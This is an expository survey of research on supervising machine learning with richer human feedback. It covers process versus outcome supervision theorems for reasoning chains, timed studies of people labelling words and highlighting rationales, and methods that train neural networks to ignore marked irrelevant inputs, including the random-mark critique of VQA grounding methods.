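Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, study how the number of examples needed for learning grows with the length of the reasoning chain. When the learner sees only final answers, this number can stay constant, grow in proportion to the length, or follow almost any pattern in between. They prove an upper bound that does not depend on the length when the examples also show the reasoning steps.

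One example is a rule that continues a secret sequence of 0s and 1s. If the prompt is the first three digits of the sequence and the chain has 100 steps, the final answer shows only digit 103, while the demonstrated chain shows digits 4 to 103. More generally, a chain of 100 steps contains 100 examples of how to produce the next step.

This requires that the same rule produce every step and that the rule be learnable. The bound doesn't grow with the chain's length, but it can still be large for complicated rules. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds that seeing the whole chain can keep the number of mistakes from growing with the chain's length.

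*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses a stricter test that requires the whole chain to be right, so one wrong token (a word or piece of a word) makes the whole output wrong. The method of Hanneke and colleagues also learns to reproduce the entire chain, so their guarantee covers more than the final answer.

### When demonstrations mislead

The guarantee that steps never hurt fails if the learner cannot reproduce them. For example, a teacher might do sums on an abacus and record the bead positions, while all of the learner's candidate rules write digits. One candidate may get every sum right, but none matches the teacher's steps. A learner that minimises mismatches with the whole demonstration then scores all candidates equally and may choose any of them. If it ignored the steps, it could still learn the correct rule from the answers.

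Altabaa and colleagues prove a more general bound for such cases. Demonstrations help if rules that give worse answers also match the demonstrated steps less well. If that link is weak, learning from answers alone can be better. A learner should therefore be able to give the steps less weight when they don't help it predict answers.

### Grading each step or only the outcome

For graded reasoning, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a result much less favourable to step feedback. The learner is given a fixed collection of solutions and sees either a score for every step or only the total. It then tries to find a better policy, meaning a way of choosing each next step.

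The method first looks for step scores that add up to the observed totals, then trains on these estimated scores as if a person had provided them. Suppose two openings, A and B, lead to the same situation, which allows two endings, C and D. The totals are 0.9 for A then C, 0.5 for A then D, and 0.6 for B then C. These totals imply that C is 0.4 better than D and that A is 0.3 better than B. They don't determine whether A contributed 0.5 and C 0.4, or the other way round, but this doesn't matter because both versions predict the same total for every solution.

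Their theorem extends this idea to long solutions and noisy estimates, showing that outcome supervision needs no more data than process supervision, up to factors that are polynomial in the number of steps. Those factors leave room for a large practical difference. In their bound, the number of examples needed to estimate the scores grows with the cube of the number of steps, which is 8,000 for a 20-step solution. This is an upper limit, not a measured gap, but it means that their suggestion that any practical advantage of process supervision "likely stems from algorithmic limitations" claims more than the theorem proves.

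The theorem also requires the collection to adequately cover the steps that the new policy would take, in the situations where it would take them. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two options, the collection contains random choices, and the new policy always takes the first option. The policy's complete solution appears only once in about a million random ones. But if different paths lead back to the same situations, the policy takes each step only twice as often as the collection does, and the theorem's coverage requirement depends only on this factor of two.

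That advantage largely disappears for a language model that writes one token at a time. Its situation at each step includes all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole solutions. In the example, the factor rises from two to a million. The equivalence is therefore least informative for the models that people most want to train. This doesn't prove that step scores would solve the problem, because guarantees for process supervision also depend on coverage.

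A developer can also compute step scores from outcomes, without anyone grading the steps. The developer has a model finish a partial solution many times and measures how often it succeeds. If a new step raises the success rate from 60% to 80%, that step's score is +0.2. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding these changes in success rate preserves the best policy when the estimates are exact. Rewarding the success rates themselves can select a worse policy, because a model can then earn reward just for reaching promising partial solutions.

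### When the outcome reveals too little

Coverage can fail badly in long chains. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) models a process in which each later step makes it harder to tell a good early step from a bad one. The evidence the outcome provides about an early step shrinks by a constant factor with each later step, so the data needed to judge an early step grows exponentially with its distance from the end.

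Emadi's example is a 50-stage semiconductor production line with 10,000 tested wafers. If each stage preserves 85% of the signal, the final test can evaluate only about the last 47 stages. If each preserves 90%, the limit is about 72 stages, so the final test is enough for all 50. At 85%, doubling the number of wafers would extend the limit by only about four stages. Emadi notes that this does not contradict Jia and colleagues, because the coverage factor grows exponentially in such processes. For a language model, the main uncertainty is how much signal each reasoning step preserves.

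Very short chains can also be hard to learn from outcome scores alone. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that collect their own data. They again find that outcome scores are nearly as useful as step scores when coverage is good. But they construct a two-step problem in which a learner with step scores needs roughly d²/ε² attempts, where d is the number of dimensions of the reward rule and ε is the tolerated shortfall in reward. With outcome scores alone, the number of attempts grows exponentially with d.

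### A gap of n/ln n, and errors in the marks

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), gives a more specific estimate for the different task of training a verifier to judge whether a solution reaches the right answer. Guo states that, for solutions with n steps, outcome supervision needs about n/ln n times as many labelled solutions as process supervision, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

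The claimed gap exists only if the reasoning is non-redundant, meaning two models can give the same answers equally often while reasoning differently. For example, one model may calculate 15% of 80 by adding 10% and 5%, while another multiplies 80 by 0.15. Guo finds at most a constant-factor difference if the answers already reveal everything the steps would.

The argument for the gap starts with n models, each weak at a different step but all with the same overall success rate. Step labels reveal the weak step directly, whereas final marks do not. However, the two error bounds in Guo's theorem do not by themselves produce the stated ratio. Both grow in proportion to n, and for 20 steps and 10,000 examples they differ by a factor of only about 1.5. The ratio of n/ln n therefore depends on the argument about the hidden weak step and is better treated as a plausible estimate than as a settled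 law. In Guo's experiment on mathematics problems averaging about 14 steps, the ratio was 4.8, close to the 5.4 that the formula gives without noise.

Guo also considers random errors in the step labels. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the advantage is multiplied by (1 − 2η)², the same factor that applies to random errors in output labels. The table applies this factor to the n/ln n estimate, assuming that the final marks are correct.

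| Share of wrong step labels | Advantage at 20 steps | Advantage at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7 times | 21.7 times |
| 10% | 4.3 times | 13.9 times |
| 20% | 2.4 times | 7.8 times |
| 30% | 1.1 times | 3.5 times |

At 20 steps, the advantage almost disappears once 30% of the step labels are wrong. The formula doesn't cover consistent errors, such as a grader rejecting every valid but unfamiliar method.

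### Why the results are compatible

The theorems differ in what the learner receives, what it has to learn and what they assume about the data.

| Source | Feedback on steps | Learner used for comparison | Advantage of step feedback | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altabaa and colleagues | Correct steps to imitate | Sees questions and answers only | From none to unlimited | The learner can reproduce the steps |
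| Jia and colleagues | A score for each step | Sees the same solutions with total scores | At most polynomial in the number of steps | Adequate coverage |
| Guo | A right-or-wrong mark for each step | Sees the same solutions with final marks | About n/ln n | Non-redundant reasoning |
| Emadi | A right-or-wrong mark for each step | Sees the same solutions with final marks | Can be exponential for early steps | Every step blurs the signal |

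In Jia and colleagues' theorem, the learner with outcome scores already sees the steps, so a thousandfold gain from demonstrated steps doesn't conflict with the equivalence for graded steps. Guo's ratio is also compatible with the theorem, because it is smaller than n and "up to polynomial factors" allows a gap of n or even n³. Emadi's exponential gap arises where coverage fails, and the equivalence gives no useful guarantee there.

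Guo's ratio also compares numbers of solutions, not marks. If 1,000 solutions of 20 steps each are enough with process supervision, graders have to give 20,000 marks. Outcome supervision would need about 6,700 solutions but only one mark for each, so process supervision takes about three times as many marks, even though it is more sample-efficient. Process supervision could still save time if graders have to read every step to judge the outcome anyway, as with a proof. For problems with known numerical answers, a program can check the 6,700 results with almost no human effort.

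## Timed studies of people labelling features

Measuring human effort in time instead of number of examples can reverse the result of a comparison, as it did for the marks on reasoning steps. Labelling time is easy to measure when the features are words, and several research groups measured it between 2005 and 2011. Their volunteers sorted news stories, forum messages and film reviews into categories and judged which words indicated the category.

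Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) report the most detailed results in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*. They first measured how much perfect feature labels could help, then how close people came to providing them.

### Perfect feature labels

The experiments covered 42 problems. In 40 of them, a classifier had to pick out the documents on one topic from a large collection. The topics were ten subjects in Reuters news, 20 online discussion groups and ten news events such as Hurricane Mitch. The other two problems were to separate baseball from hockey and cars from motorcycles. The classifier was a support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each feature, as the simple email filter does. The features were single words and two- or three-word phrases. Training started with two labelled documents. In each later round, the classifier picked the document it was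 least certain about and received its label, a procedure called active learning.

Raghavan and colleagues replaced the person with an oracle, a program that used all the labels to rank the features by how much each one revealed about the topic. The classifier used only the top-ranked features. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of the documents it picked that were on the topic) and recall (the share of the on-topic documents that it picked) and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

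| Problems | 7 documents, all features | 7 documents, oracle's features | 22 documents, all features | 22 documents, oracle's features | 1,000 documents, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters topics | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Discussion groups | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| News events | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
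| Cars or motorcycles | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

With seven labelled documents, the oracle's features tripled the average score on the discussion groups. With 22 documents, the gain was smaller everywhere except on the news events. These gains are all optimistic estimates, because Raghavan and colleagues also chose the list length that worked best for each problem.

Individual topics could gain far more than the average. On the motorcycle group, Raghavan and colleagues raised the classifier's score with 22 documents from 0.21 to 0.71. The classifier reached only 0.52 with 1,000 random documents and every feature. About one document in 20 concerned motorcycles, so 1,000 random documents contained only about 50 useful examples.

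The advantage shrinks as labelled documents accumulate because the documents start to show which words matter. Two documents give little evidence for preferring one word over another, so training spreads the weight over all the words. After hundreds of documents, most chance associations have disappeared. A short list also starts to lower scores because it leaves out words that are weak evidence individually but useful together. In 31 of the 42 problems, the best list for 22 documents was at least as long as the best list for seven, and with 1,000 documents the full set of features gave better scores.

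### Ten minutes of human work

Eight volunteers then took the oracle's place on five of the problems. Six were graduate students and two worked for a technology company. For each problem, Raghavan and colleagues mixed the oracle's top 20 features with others from much further down the list. The volunteers marked each one as relevant or not, and afterwards labelled 15 documents.

Participants took an average of 2.82 seconds to judge a feature and 14.31 seconds to label a document. At that rate, a person could judge about 213 features or label about 42 documents in ten minutes.

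The volunteers' feature labels had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.65, so they found about 13 of the oracle's 20 features and marked roughly nine others. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents, which took about 12 minutes to label, scored only 0.35 and 0.38. The volunteers missed some features because they lacked context. One rejected "ct" as a sign of a story about company earnings, and realised only when reading the documents that it stood for cents. Another volunteer, who had no background in finance, often confused earnings with acquisitions when labelling documents, but missed only six of the 20 features and marked only five wrong ones. People can apparently recognise an informative word even when they struggle to classify the document.

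Raghavan and colleagues used these judgements in simulated training. In each round, the classifier received one document label and a volunteer's verdicts on ten features, and it multiplied the counts of the features marked relevant by ten. Training penalises large weights, and raising a word's counts lets the classifier rely on that word with a smaller weight. The classifier could still use features that nobody marked, which limited the harm when volunteers missed a relevant one. The last row of the table gives the human time each column would take at the measured speeds.

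| Problem | 7 documents | 7 documents, 50 features judged | 22 documents | 22 documents, 200 features judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Human time | 1.7 minutes | 4.0 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 14.6 minutes |

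Feature labels helped on every problem when the number of documents was the same, but their benefit was much less clear when the labelling time was similar. On four of the five problems, five minutes of labelling documents scored 0.03 to 0.11 higher than four minutes of labelling both documents and features. The exception was Hurricane Mitch, where labelling both scored much higher. Words like "storm" and "damage" are also common in stories about Hurricane George, so the name "Mitch" is a very useful feature, and a person spots it at once.

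The last column probably overstates the time needed. On the Hurricane Mitch problem, feature labels collected after the tenth round added little, because the most useful words had usually appeared by then. A person who stopped there would label 100 features and 22 documents, which would take ten minutes.

The volunteers' mistakes had little effect when there were few documents. With seven documents, their labels scored at most 0.06 below the oracle's top 20 features, and they scored higher than the oracle's on Hurricane Mitch. With 22 documents, they scored about 0.1 lower on two tasks, baseball and hockey, and cars and motorcycles. Raghavan and colleagues also tried using words from written descriptions of the ten news events, without anyone checking the words for relevance. These words raised the average score from 0.09 to 0.24 with seven documents, but only from 0.18 to 0.22 with 22 documents,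 compared with 0.32 for the oracle's features.

### Words instead of documents

In those experiments, the classifier always learned from some labelled documents too. Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, trained classifiers without any. Their users also gave more information about each word by naming the category it indicated, such as hockey for "puck".

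The training method takes all the unlabelled messages that contain "puck" and averages the model's predictions for them. It then compares this average with a target of 90% hockey and 10% baseball. The penalty for each labelled word is

the sum over categories of p × ln(p/q),

where p is the target share and q is the predicted share. If the model predicts 50% hockey, the penalty is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. At 90% it is zero. A second penalty favours many small weights over a few large ones. If "goal" often appears alongside "puck", the model therefore gives "goal" some weight too, although nobody labelled it.

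Three people each labelled 100 words and then 100 documents for three classification problems: IBM or Mac computers, medicine or space, and baseball or hockey. A clustering program proposed the words without access to any labels, while active learning chose the documents. Labelling words was 3.7 times as fast, and the resulting models were on average 1 percentage point more accurate than those trained on the documents.

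In one extreme case, 30 seconds of a user's word labels for IBM and Mac gave a better model than 12 minutes of the same user's document labels. The only words that all three users labelled for this problem were "hp", "dos", "ibm", "apple" and "mac", and a few such words are enough to classify most messages. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of labelling words, because the method for learning from documents was erratic. Its accuracy rose and fell from one half-minute to the next, and after 90 seconds of another user's work on baseball and hockey it was still no better than chance.

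The users found 96% of the words that an oracle would have labelled, but only 62% of their labels matched the oracle's. Druck and colleagues inspected the extra words and found that most were moderately relevant. The oracle was strict, and the users' extra labels were closer to weak evidence than to falsehoods. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the method copes with labels that are actually wrong. Such labels might be harmful, because without document labels, training has little to correct them with.

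How the program chose the words made a large difference. In simulations with a perfect labeller, 50 ideal candidate words for baseball and hockey were worth about 200 labelled documents. When the clustering program proposed the 50 words, the labeller kept about 11, which were worth about 40 documents. For sorting university web pages, 100 proposed words were worth 20 documents. At a rate of 3.7 words in the time it takes to label one document, going through those 100 words would take as long as labelling 27 documents, although rejecting a word is probably quicker than labelling it.

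### A tool that accepts both

Settles (2011), in *Closing the Loop*, let users decide how to divide their time between labelling documents and labelling words. The system, DUALIST, shows documents on the left of the screen and suggested words on the right, in one column per category. Users can also type in words of their own.

The program uses a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word appears in each category. Labelling "inning" as a baseball word adds 50 imaginary occurrences of it in baseball messages. The program uses the word labels to classify the unlabelled documents provisionally, then counts again with those documents included at a tenth of the normal weight. If a user assigns a word to the wrong category, about 50 real occurrences in the right one cancel the error, so document labels can eventually outweigh a bad word label.

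Five members of Settles's research group used the system for six minutes on each of three collections: university web pages, science discussion groups and film reviews. Each also spent six minutes per collection labelling only documents the program chose, and another six labelling random ones. This is the cleanest equal-time comparison among these studies, because real people worked under a time limit with the program responding to them.

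In 13 of the 15 trials, labelling both words and documents gave better results than labelling documents alone, and it often reached 90% of the accuracy of a classifier trained on the full labelled collection. In the other two, it was not noticeably worse. In one of these, the user labelled only four words, all typed in by hand, and ignored every suggestion. In the other, the user assigned 71% of the words they labelled to the category "course". Some of these were doubtful choices, such as "instructor", which also appears on faculty members' pages, and the classifier became biased towards "course".

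Users took 3.2 seconds to label a suggested word, 5.9 to add one of their own and 10.8 to label a document. They spent most of the first three minutes on words and most of the last three on documents. Settles suggests that this is because the obvious words run out. That fits Raghavan and colleagues' finding that feature labels after the tenth round added little, and it is a good reason to let people switch from words to documents.

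Forcing a labeller to keep labelling words can reduce accuracy. This happened in a simulation on Reuters news, where an oracle that had to label 100 words linked "south" to acquisitions and "proven" to gold. On the three other collections tested, though, 90 extra word labels helped much more than 100 labelled documents.

The results also depend on the training method. Settles tried the method of Druck and colleagues with ten ideal words per category, and it scored 49.9% on baseball and hockey, no better than chance. The DUALIST method scored 96.9% with the same words. Druck and colleagues had reported a score of 0.915 from about 11 words in total. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear, but good word labels evidently don't guarantee a good classifier.

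### Features that people choose themselves

Most of the users described so far judged words that a program had picked. In *End-User Feature Labeling* (Wong, Oberst and colleagues, 2011), 43 people with no background in computer science or machine learning chose their own. They read 24 forum messages, already sorted by topic (computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space), and highlighted anything that seemed typical of the topic.

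Participants had up to twelve minutes and produced 32 features each on average. If they used all of the time, they spent about 22 seconds per feature, including reading, which is longer than Raghavan and colleagues' volunteers needed to label a whole document. Finding a good word may take longer than recognising one on a list.

The participants' features were also less informative than the ideal ones chosen by the oracle, averaging 0.035 against 0.078 on a measure of how much information a feature gives about the topic. About 40% of the participants' features were not single words that the classifier already used. Phrases such as "space shuttle" were about as informative as single words, and features involving punctuation, such as "for sale" together with "$", were slightly more so. Combinations of separate words, such as "cold" with "flu", scored only 0.011. They are rare, though they may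 be good evidence when they occur.

Wong and colleagues tested two ways of using the labels. The first was a support vector machine that scales up the labelled features and treats each as a tiny extra document. The second, their own method, fits a new classifier for every message and gives more weight to training examples from a category if the message contains features that the user linked to that category. With ten ideal words per topic, their method raised the F1 score from 0.65 to 0.78, and the support vector machine raised it from 0.64 to 0.75.

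With the participants' real choices, both methods still improved on average, but by less, and for some participants the classifier got worse. These declines were more frequent and larger with the support vector machine. When it used only labels for words it already had, its average improvement was no longer statistically significant. An evaluation with ideal labels would have made the two methods look much closer than they were in practice. Wong and colleagues did not ask anyone to spend the twelve minutes labelling more messages instead, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing features was the best use of the time.

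Some of the gap between people and the oracle may be due to people avoiding spurious features. The oracle's best word for medicine was "writes", which no participant chose. The word has no obvious connection to medicine and may reflect how members of that group quoted each other. If so, a classifier that relied on it would fail on medical messages from elsewhere. But the test messages came from the same groups as the training messages, so using the word improved the oracle's results in the experiment.

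### Single words and simple classifiers

None of these word-labelling experiments was designed to test classifiers under distribution shift. They show that feature labels can speed up learning, but not that the resulting models are more reliable when conditions change.

The tasks were also unusually well suited to feature labels. Most adults know that "puck" suggests a message is about hockey, and this holds for nearly every message containing the word. The features that matter in a chest X-ray or a long chatbot answer are harder to name and harder to judge in three seconds. Raghavan, Druck and Settles also timed only 16 people in total, at least ten of whom worked or studied in computer science or machine learning.

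The classifiers began with no knowledge of language, so a person who labelled "puck" as a hockey word gave the classifier information it would otherwise have had to learn from examples. A current language model already associates the word with hockey, so the same label would add almost nothing. Feature labels could still save time where a category is personal or unusual, or where the model relies on the wrong evidence, but the speed-ups from 2006 to 2011 are a poor guide to how much.

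### Highlighted evidence

Annotators can give a rationale without thinking of a feature that holds for every document. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), annotators labelled film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the phrases that justified the label. One of the researchers highlighted phrases in 1,800 reviews, averaging 8.6 per review.

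For each highlighted phrase, the training program makes a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. It then requires the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy. For a positive review, the condition is

score(original) − score(copy) ≥ μ,

where μ is a margin that the researchers tune. The classifier may violate the condition at a cost, so a careless highlight doesn't have to determine the result.

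With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. They helped only when used with the full text. Training on the highlighted phrases alone gave lower accuracy than training on the reviews with those phrases removed.

Zaidan and colleagues also timed four annotators on 50 reviews with highlighting and 50 without. Highlighting multiplied the annotators' times by 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5, after adjusting for review length. The researchers describe a doubling as typical, since annotators already have to find the evidence to decide on a label.

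If highlighting doubles the time per review, highlighting phrases in 800 reviews takes as long as labelling another 800. The highlights raised accuracy from 86.9% to 89.3%, whereas the extra reviews raised it to 88.5%. The test set had only 200 reviews, though, so the difference comes to fewer than two reviews. The annotator who took 4.5 times as long with highlighting could have labelled 3,600 reviews in the time needed to label and highlight 800, and the extra labels might well have raised accuracy more than the highlights.

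Highlighting only some of the reviews looks like a better use of time. With 1,600 reviews, highlighting half of them was enough to reach 91.7%. The benefit of rationales grew with the number of reviews, from 2.4 points at 800 to 3.7 at 1,600, whereas the benefit of feature labels shrank. This is probably because every new review brings new highlights, while a list of obvious words is soon complete.

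The annotators often agreed on the evidence but sometimes drew opposite conclusions from it. In four cases, one annotator highlighted a phrase as evidence that a review was positive, and another highlighted part of the same phrase as evidence that it was negative. One of these phrases began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". So an annotator can choose sensible evidence and still use it to support the wrong label.

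The main experiment used highlights from a single annotator, who already knew the correct labels. A 2008 follow-up, *Modeling Annotators*, reports significant improvements with each annotator's highlights, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to the first annotator. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found that computer-generated highlights helped just as much as human ones, so the extra human time may have been unnecessary, at least for film reviews. Later researchers applied the same idea to neural networks.

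### Whether giving reasons improves the labels

Asking for a reason could also make the annotator more careful, which would help even if training never used the reason. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) studied this with workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers rated how relevant web pages were to search queries and had to give a reason for each rating. Across 10,000 judgements, experienced workers took almost no longer when they had to explain their ratings.

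*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer report from the same team, concludes that rationales made the judgements more reliable. It too describes 10,000 judgements of web pages, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. The team had already scaled up the design in *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), collecting about 25,000 judgements on 5,000 document-topic pairs.

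The improvement may be specific to difficult or subjective judgements. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators labelled 92% to 97% of the film reviews correctly with and without highlighting, which left little room for improvement. They also had to mark enough phrases to make a convincing case, which might be why their rationales took much longer than those of the experienced crowd workers.

Asking people for reasons can save time overall if it makes their output labels more accurate. Suppose it cut random errors in the labels from 20% to 10%. By Angluin and Laird's formula, the learner would then need about 44% fewer labels, even if it ignored the reasons completely. Asking for reasons would therefore save time as long as each judgement took less than about 1.8 times as long as it would without them. Experienced crowd workers would meet that condition easily, but three of Zaidan and colleagues'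 four annotators would not.

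## Experiments that train neural networks on marked evidence

A developer can make a simple email filter ignore the word "Tuesday" by setting one weight to zero, but a neural network has no single weight for the stamp on an X-ray. It combines thousands of pixels over several layers, and the units that respond to the stamp may also respond to the shadow. Researchers instead have a person mark some pixels or words as relevant or irrelevant, then change the loss to penalise the network for relying on the wrong ones.

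### The "right for the right reasons" loss

The loss that Ross and colleagues use has three terms:

loss = right answers + λ₁ × right reasons + λ₂ × weight size.

The right-answers term is the usual negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Weight size is the sum of the squared weights, and penalising it keeps the network from reacting too strongly to small details. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the other terms count relative to the right-answers term.

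The right-reasons term measures how sensitive the output is to the marked pixels. It uses the gradient, which is the change in the output per unit of change in one pixel:

right reasons = sum over marked pixels of (∂(Σ ln p_k)/∂pixel)²,

where p_k is the predicted probability of label k. Unmarked pixels add nothing, so an image without marks trains the network in the ordinary way.

The marks show what is irrelevant. Ross and colleagues could have rewarded large gradients on relevant pixels instead, but nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. For example, if a network is already certain that a scan shows pneumonia, a slightly darker shadow should hardly change its answer.

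The stamped X-rays show how the terms interact. Suppose the network's only inputs are two numbers, shadow and stamp, each +1 if present and −1 if absent. It computes the score a × shadow + b × stamp and converts this into a probability of pneumonia, 1/(1 + e^−score). Shadow and stamp agree in all 1,000 training scans, so the labels constrain only the sum a + b, not a or b separately.

| Network | a | b | Right answers, per scan | Right reasons, per scan | Probability of pneumonia for a healthy patient with a stamp |
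|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the stamp | 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 14.9 | 98% |
| Uses both | 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 3.7 | 50% |
| Uses the shadow | 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 | 2% |

Without marks, the weight-size term determines which of the three networks training favours. The term is 8 for the network that uses both features and 16 for the other two, so training favours the network that uses both, even though its output points to neither diagnosis for any stamped healthy patient. Once the radiologist marks the stamp, a large enough λ₁ makes training favour the shadow network instead.

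λ₁ is hard to choose. Developers usually try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data, but held-out scans from the same hospitals have the same stamps, so the stamp network would get a perfect score. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the right-answers and right-reasons terms are about equally large. A λ₁ ten times too large or too small made little difference, but when λ₁ was far too large, the network did no better than guessing.

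They tested the loss on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares. In another test, they combined measurements of flowers with measurements of tumours so that either set predicted the label. Removing the flower measurements lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but made almost no difference to a network trained with those measurements marked as irrelevant.

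Marks could also greatly reduce the number of training examples needed. On the tiny images with a corner rule and a top-row rule, marking everything except the corners brought the network to 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. But marking only the corners, which forced the network to learn the top-row rule, lowered its accuracy until it had enough examples. Ross and colleagues suggest this happened because the top-row rule is harder to learn. So a correct mark can increase the amount of data needed if it rules out an easier rule.

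In all these experiments, the researchers had planted the shortcut and knew where it was. When nobody knows where the shortcut is, Ross and colleagues propose training one network, marking the inputs it relied on most, training a second network that avoids those inputs, and repeating the process. An expert then picks the network with the most sensible reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the first repetition recovered the accuracy of clean training, although some later networks went back to using the squares.

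### Random marks

The most serious challenge to this line of work comes from visual question answering, in which a network answers questions about photos. Networks often make little use of the photo. If the answer to most training questions that begin "What sport" is "tennis", a network can do well by always answering "tennis" to those questions. This strategy fails on the VQA-CPv2 benchmark, because the common answers in its test set differ from those in its training set.

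Two methods, HINT and SCR, used human marks to make networks rely on the photo. HINT trains the network to rank the regions of a photo by importance as people do. SCR penalises the network if an irrelevant region influences the correct answer more than a relevant one. Both raised accuracy on the benchmark by 8 to 10 percentage points. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with inverted marks, which counted irrelevant regions as relevant, and with random numbers as marks.

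| Marks | Test accuracy, HINT | Test accuracy, SCR | Training accuracy, HINT | Training accuracy, SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

The differences between human, inverted and random marks were not statistically significant. On about 90% of the test questions, a network trained with human marks and one trained with random marks were either both right or both wrong.

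Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning anything that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. All the marks interfered with learning, as the lower training accuracy shows, and the networks partly lost what they had learned about which answers were common. This loss helps on a test where those answers are no longer common, but on the ordinary version of the dataset, where they still are, human marks lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. To check their explanation, the researchers penalised a network for giving any answer, right or wrong, on 1% of the training data. It reached 48.9% on VQA-CPv2 without any marks.

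The human marks had some effect on which regions influenced the networks' answers, but this did not make the answers more accurate. The most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's, which were higher shares than with bad marks.

Outperforming a network trained without marks is therefore weak evidence that a network learned anything from its marks. Some of the earlier results hold up despite this objection. Marking the corners of the tiny images moved the network from the corner rule to the top-row rule, and general interference with learning would not explain a switch to that rule in particular.

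### Human marks that beat random ones

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted the challenge and included random marks in their own experiments. Their method adds four objectives to the ordinary loss. If the question is "What colour is the ball?", they are:

- Sufficiency: the network should answer correctly when it sees only the ball.
- Uncertainty: it should spread its probability evenly over the possible answers when it sees everything except the ball.
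- Invariance: the attributions for everything except the ball should be close to zero, much as in the loss of Ross and colleagues.
- Alignment: the attributions for the whole photo should resemble the human marks.

Sufficiency and uncertainty work by hiding parts of the photo and checking the answer, so they do not depend on attributions. The table gives accuracy on tests whose common answers differ from those in training.

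| Dataset | No marks | Human marks | Random marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated scenes | 36.8% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| Photos with generated questions | 31.8% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| Photos with questions written by people | 28.8% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

Human marks also raised accuracy by one to three points on test questions like those in training, where unlearning the common answers would not help. Random marks lowered accuracy everywhere, so the human marks must have contained useful information. But they don't account for the whole gain. On the computer-generated scenes, hiding random regions during training produced about a third of the improvement without any marks, raising accuracy to 39.1%.

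The benefit was also much smaller for a better network. LXMERT, already trained on a large collection of images and text, improved from 73.8% to 74.8% on the same scenes. Marks may help less when a network can already recognize a ball, just as the label "puck" would do little to improve a current language model.

Ying and colleagues also measured whether the networks were right for the right reasons. On the computer-generated scenes, human marks raised accuracy from 48.8% to 76.7% when only the relevant regions were visible. When irrelevant regions changed, the share of answers that stayed the same rose from 77.9% to 91.7%. Hiding random regions instead gave 73.6% and 92.6%, so these scores are poor evidence that a network has learned from a person.

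Right-reason scores are also poor predictors of reliability. Across many networks, their correlations with accuracy under distribution shift were only 0.33, 0.16 and 0.02. Accuracy on ordinary test questions had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy under distribution shift, and adding the right-reason scores did not improve the prediction. Testing a network on new conditions is a better way for a developer to find out whether it will cope with them.

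HINT and SCR may have failed partly because their marks were bad. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) point out that these networks receive a list of objects from a detection program instead of the photo itself, and the program makes mistakes. If it lists a cow as a horse, a mark on the right part of the photo teaches the network that a horse is evidence for the answer "cow". In a large dataset, only 30% of the training questions came with all the objects needed to answer them. The usual method of transferring marks from the photo to the list, which matches them by position, selected 5.4 objects per question, of which only 2.6 were correct.

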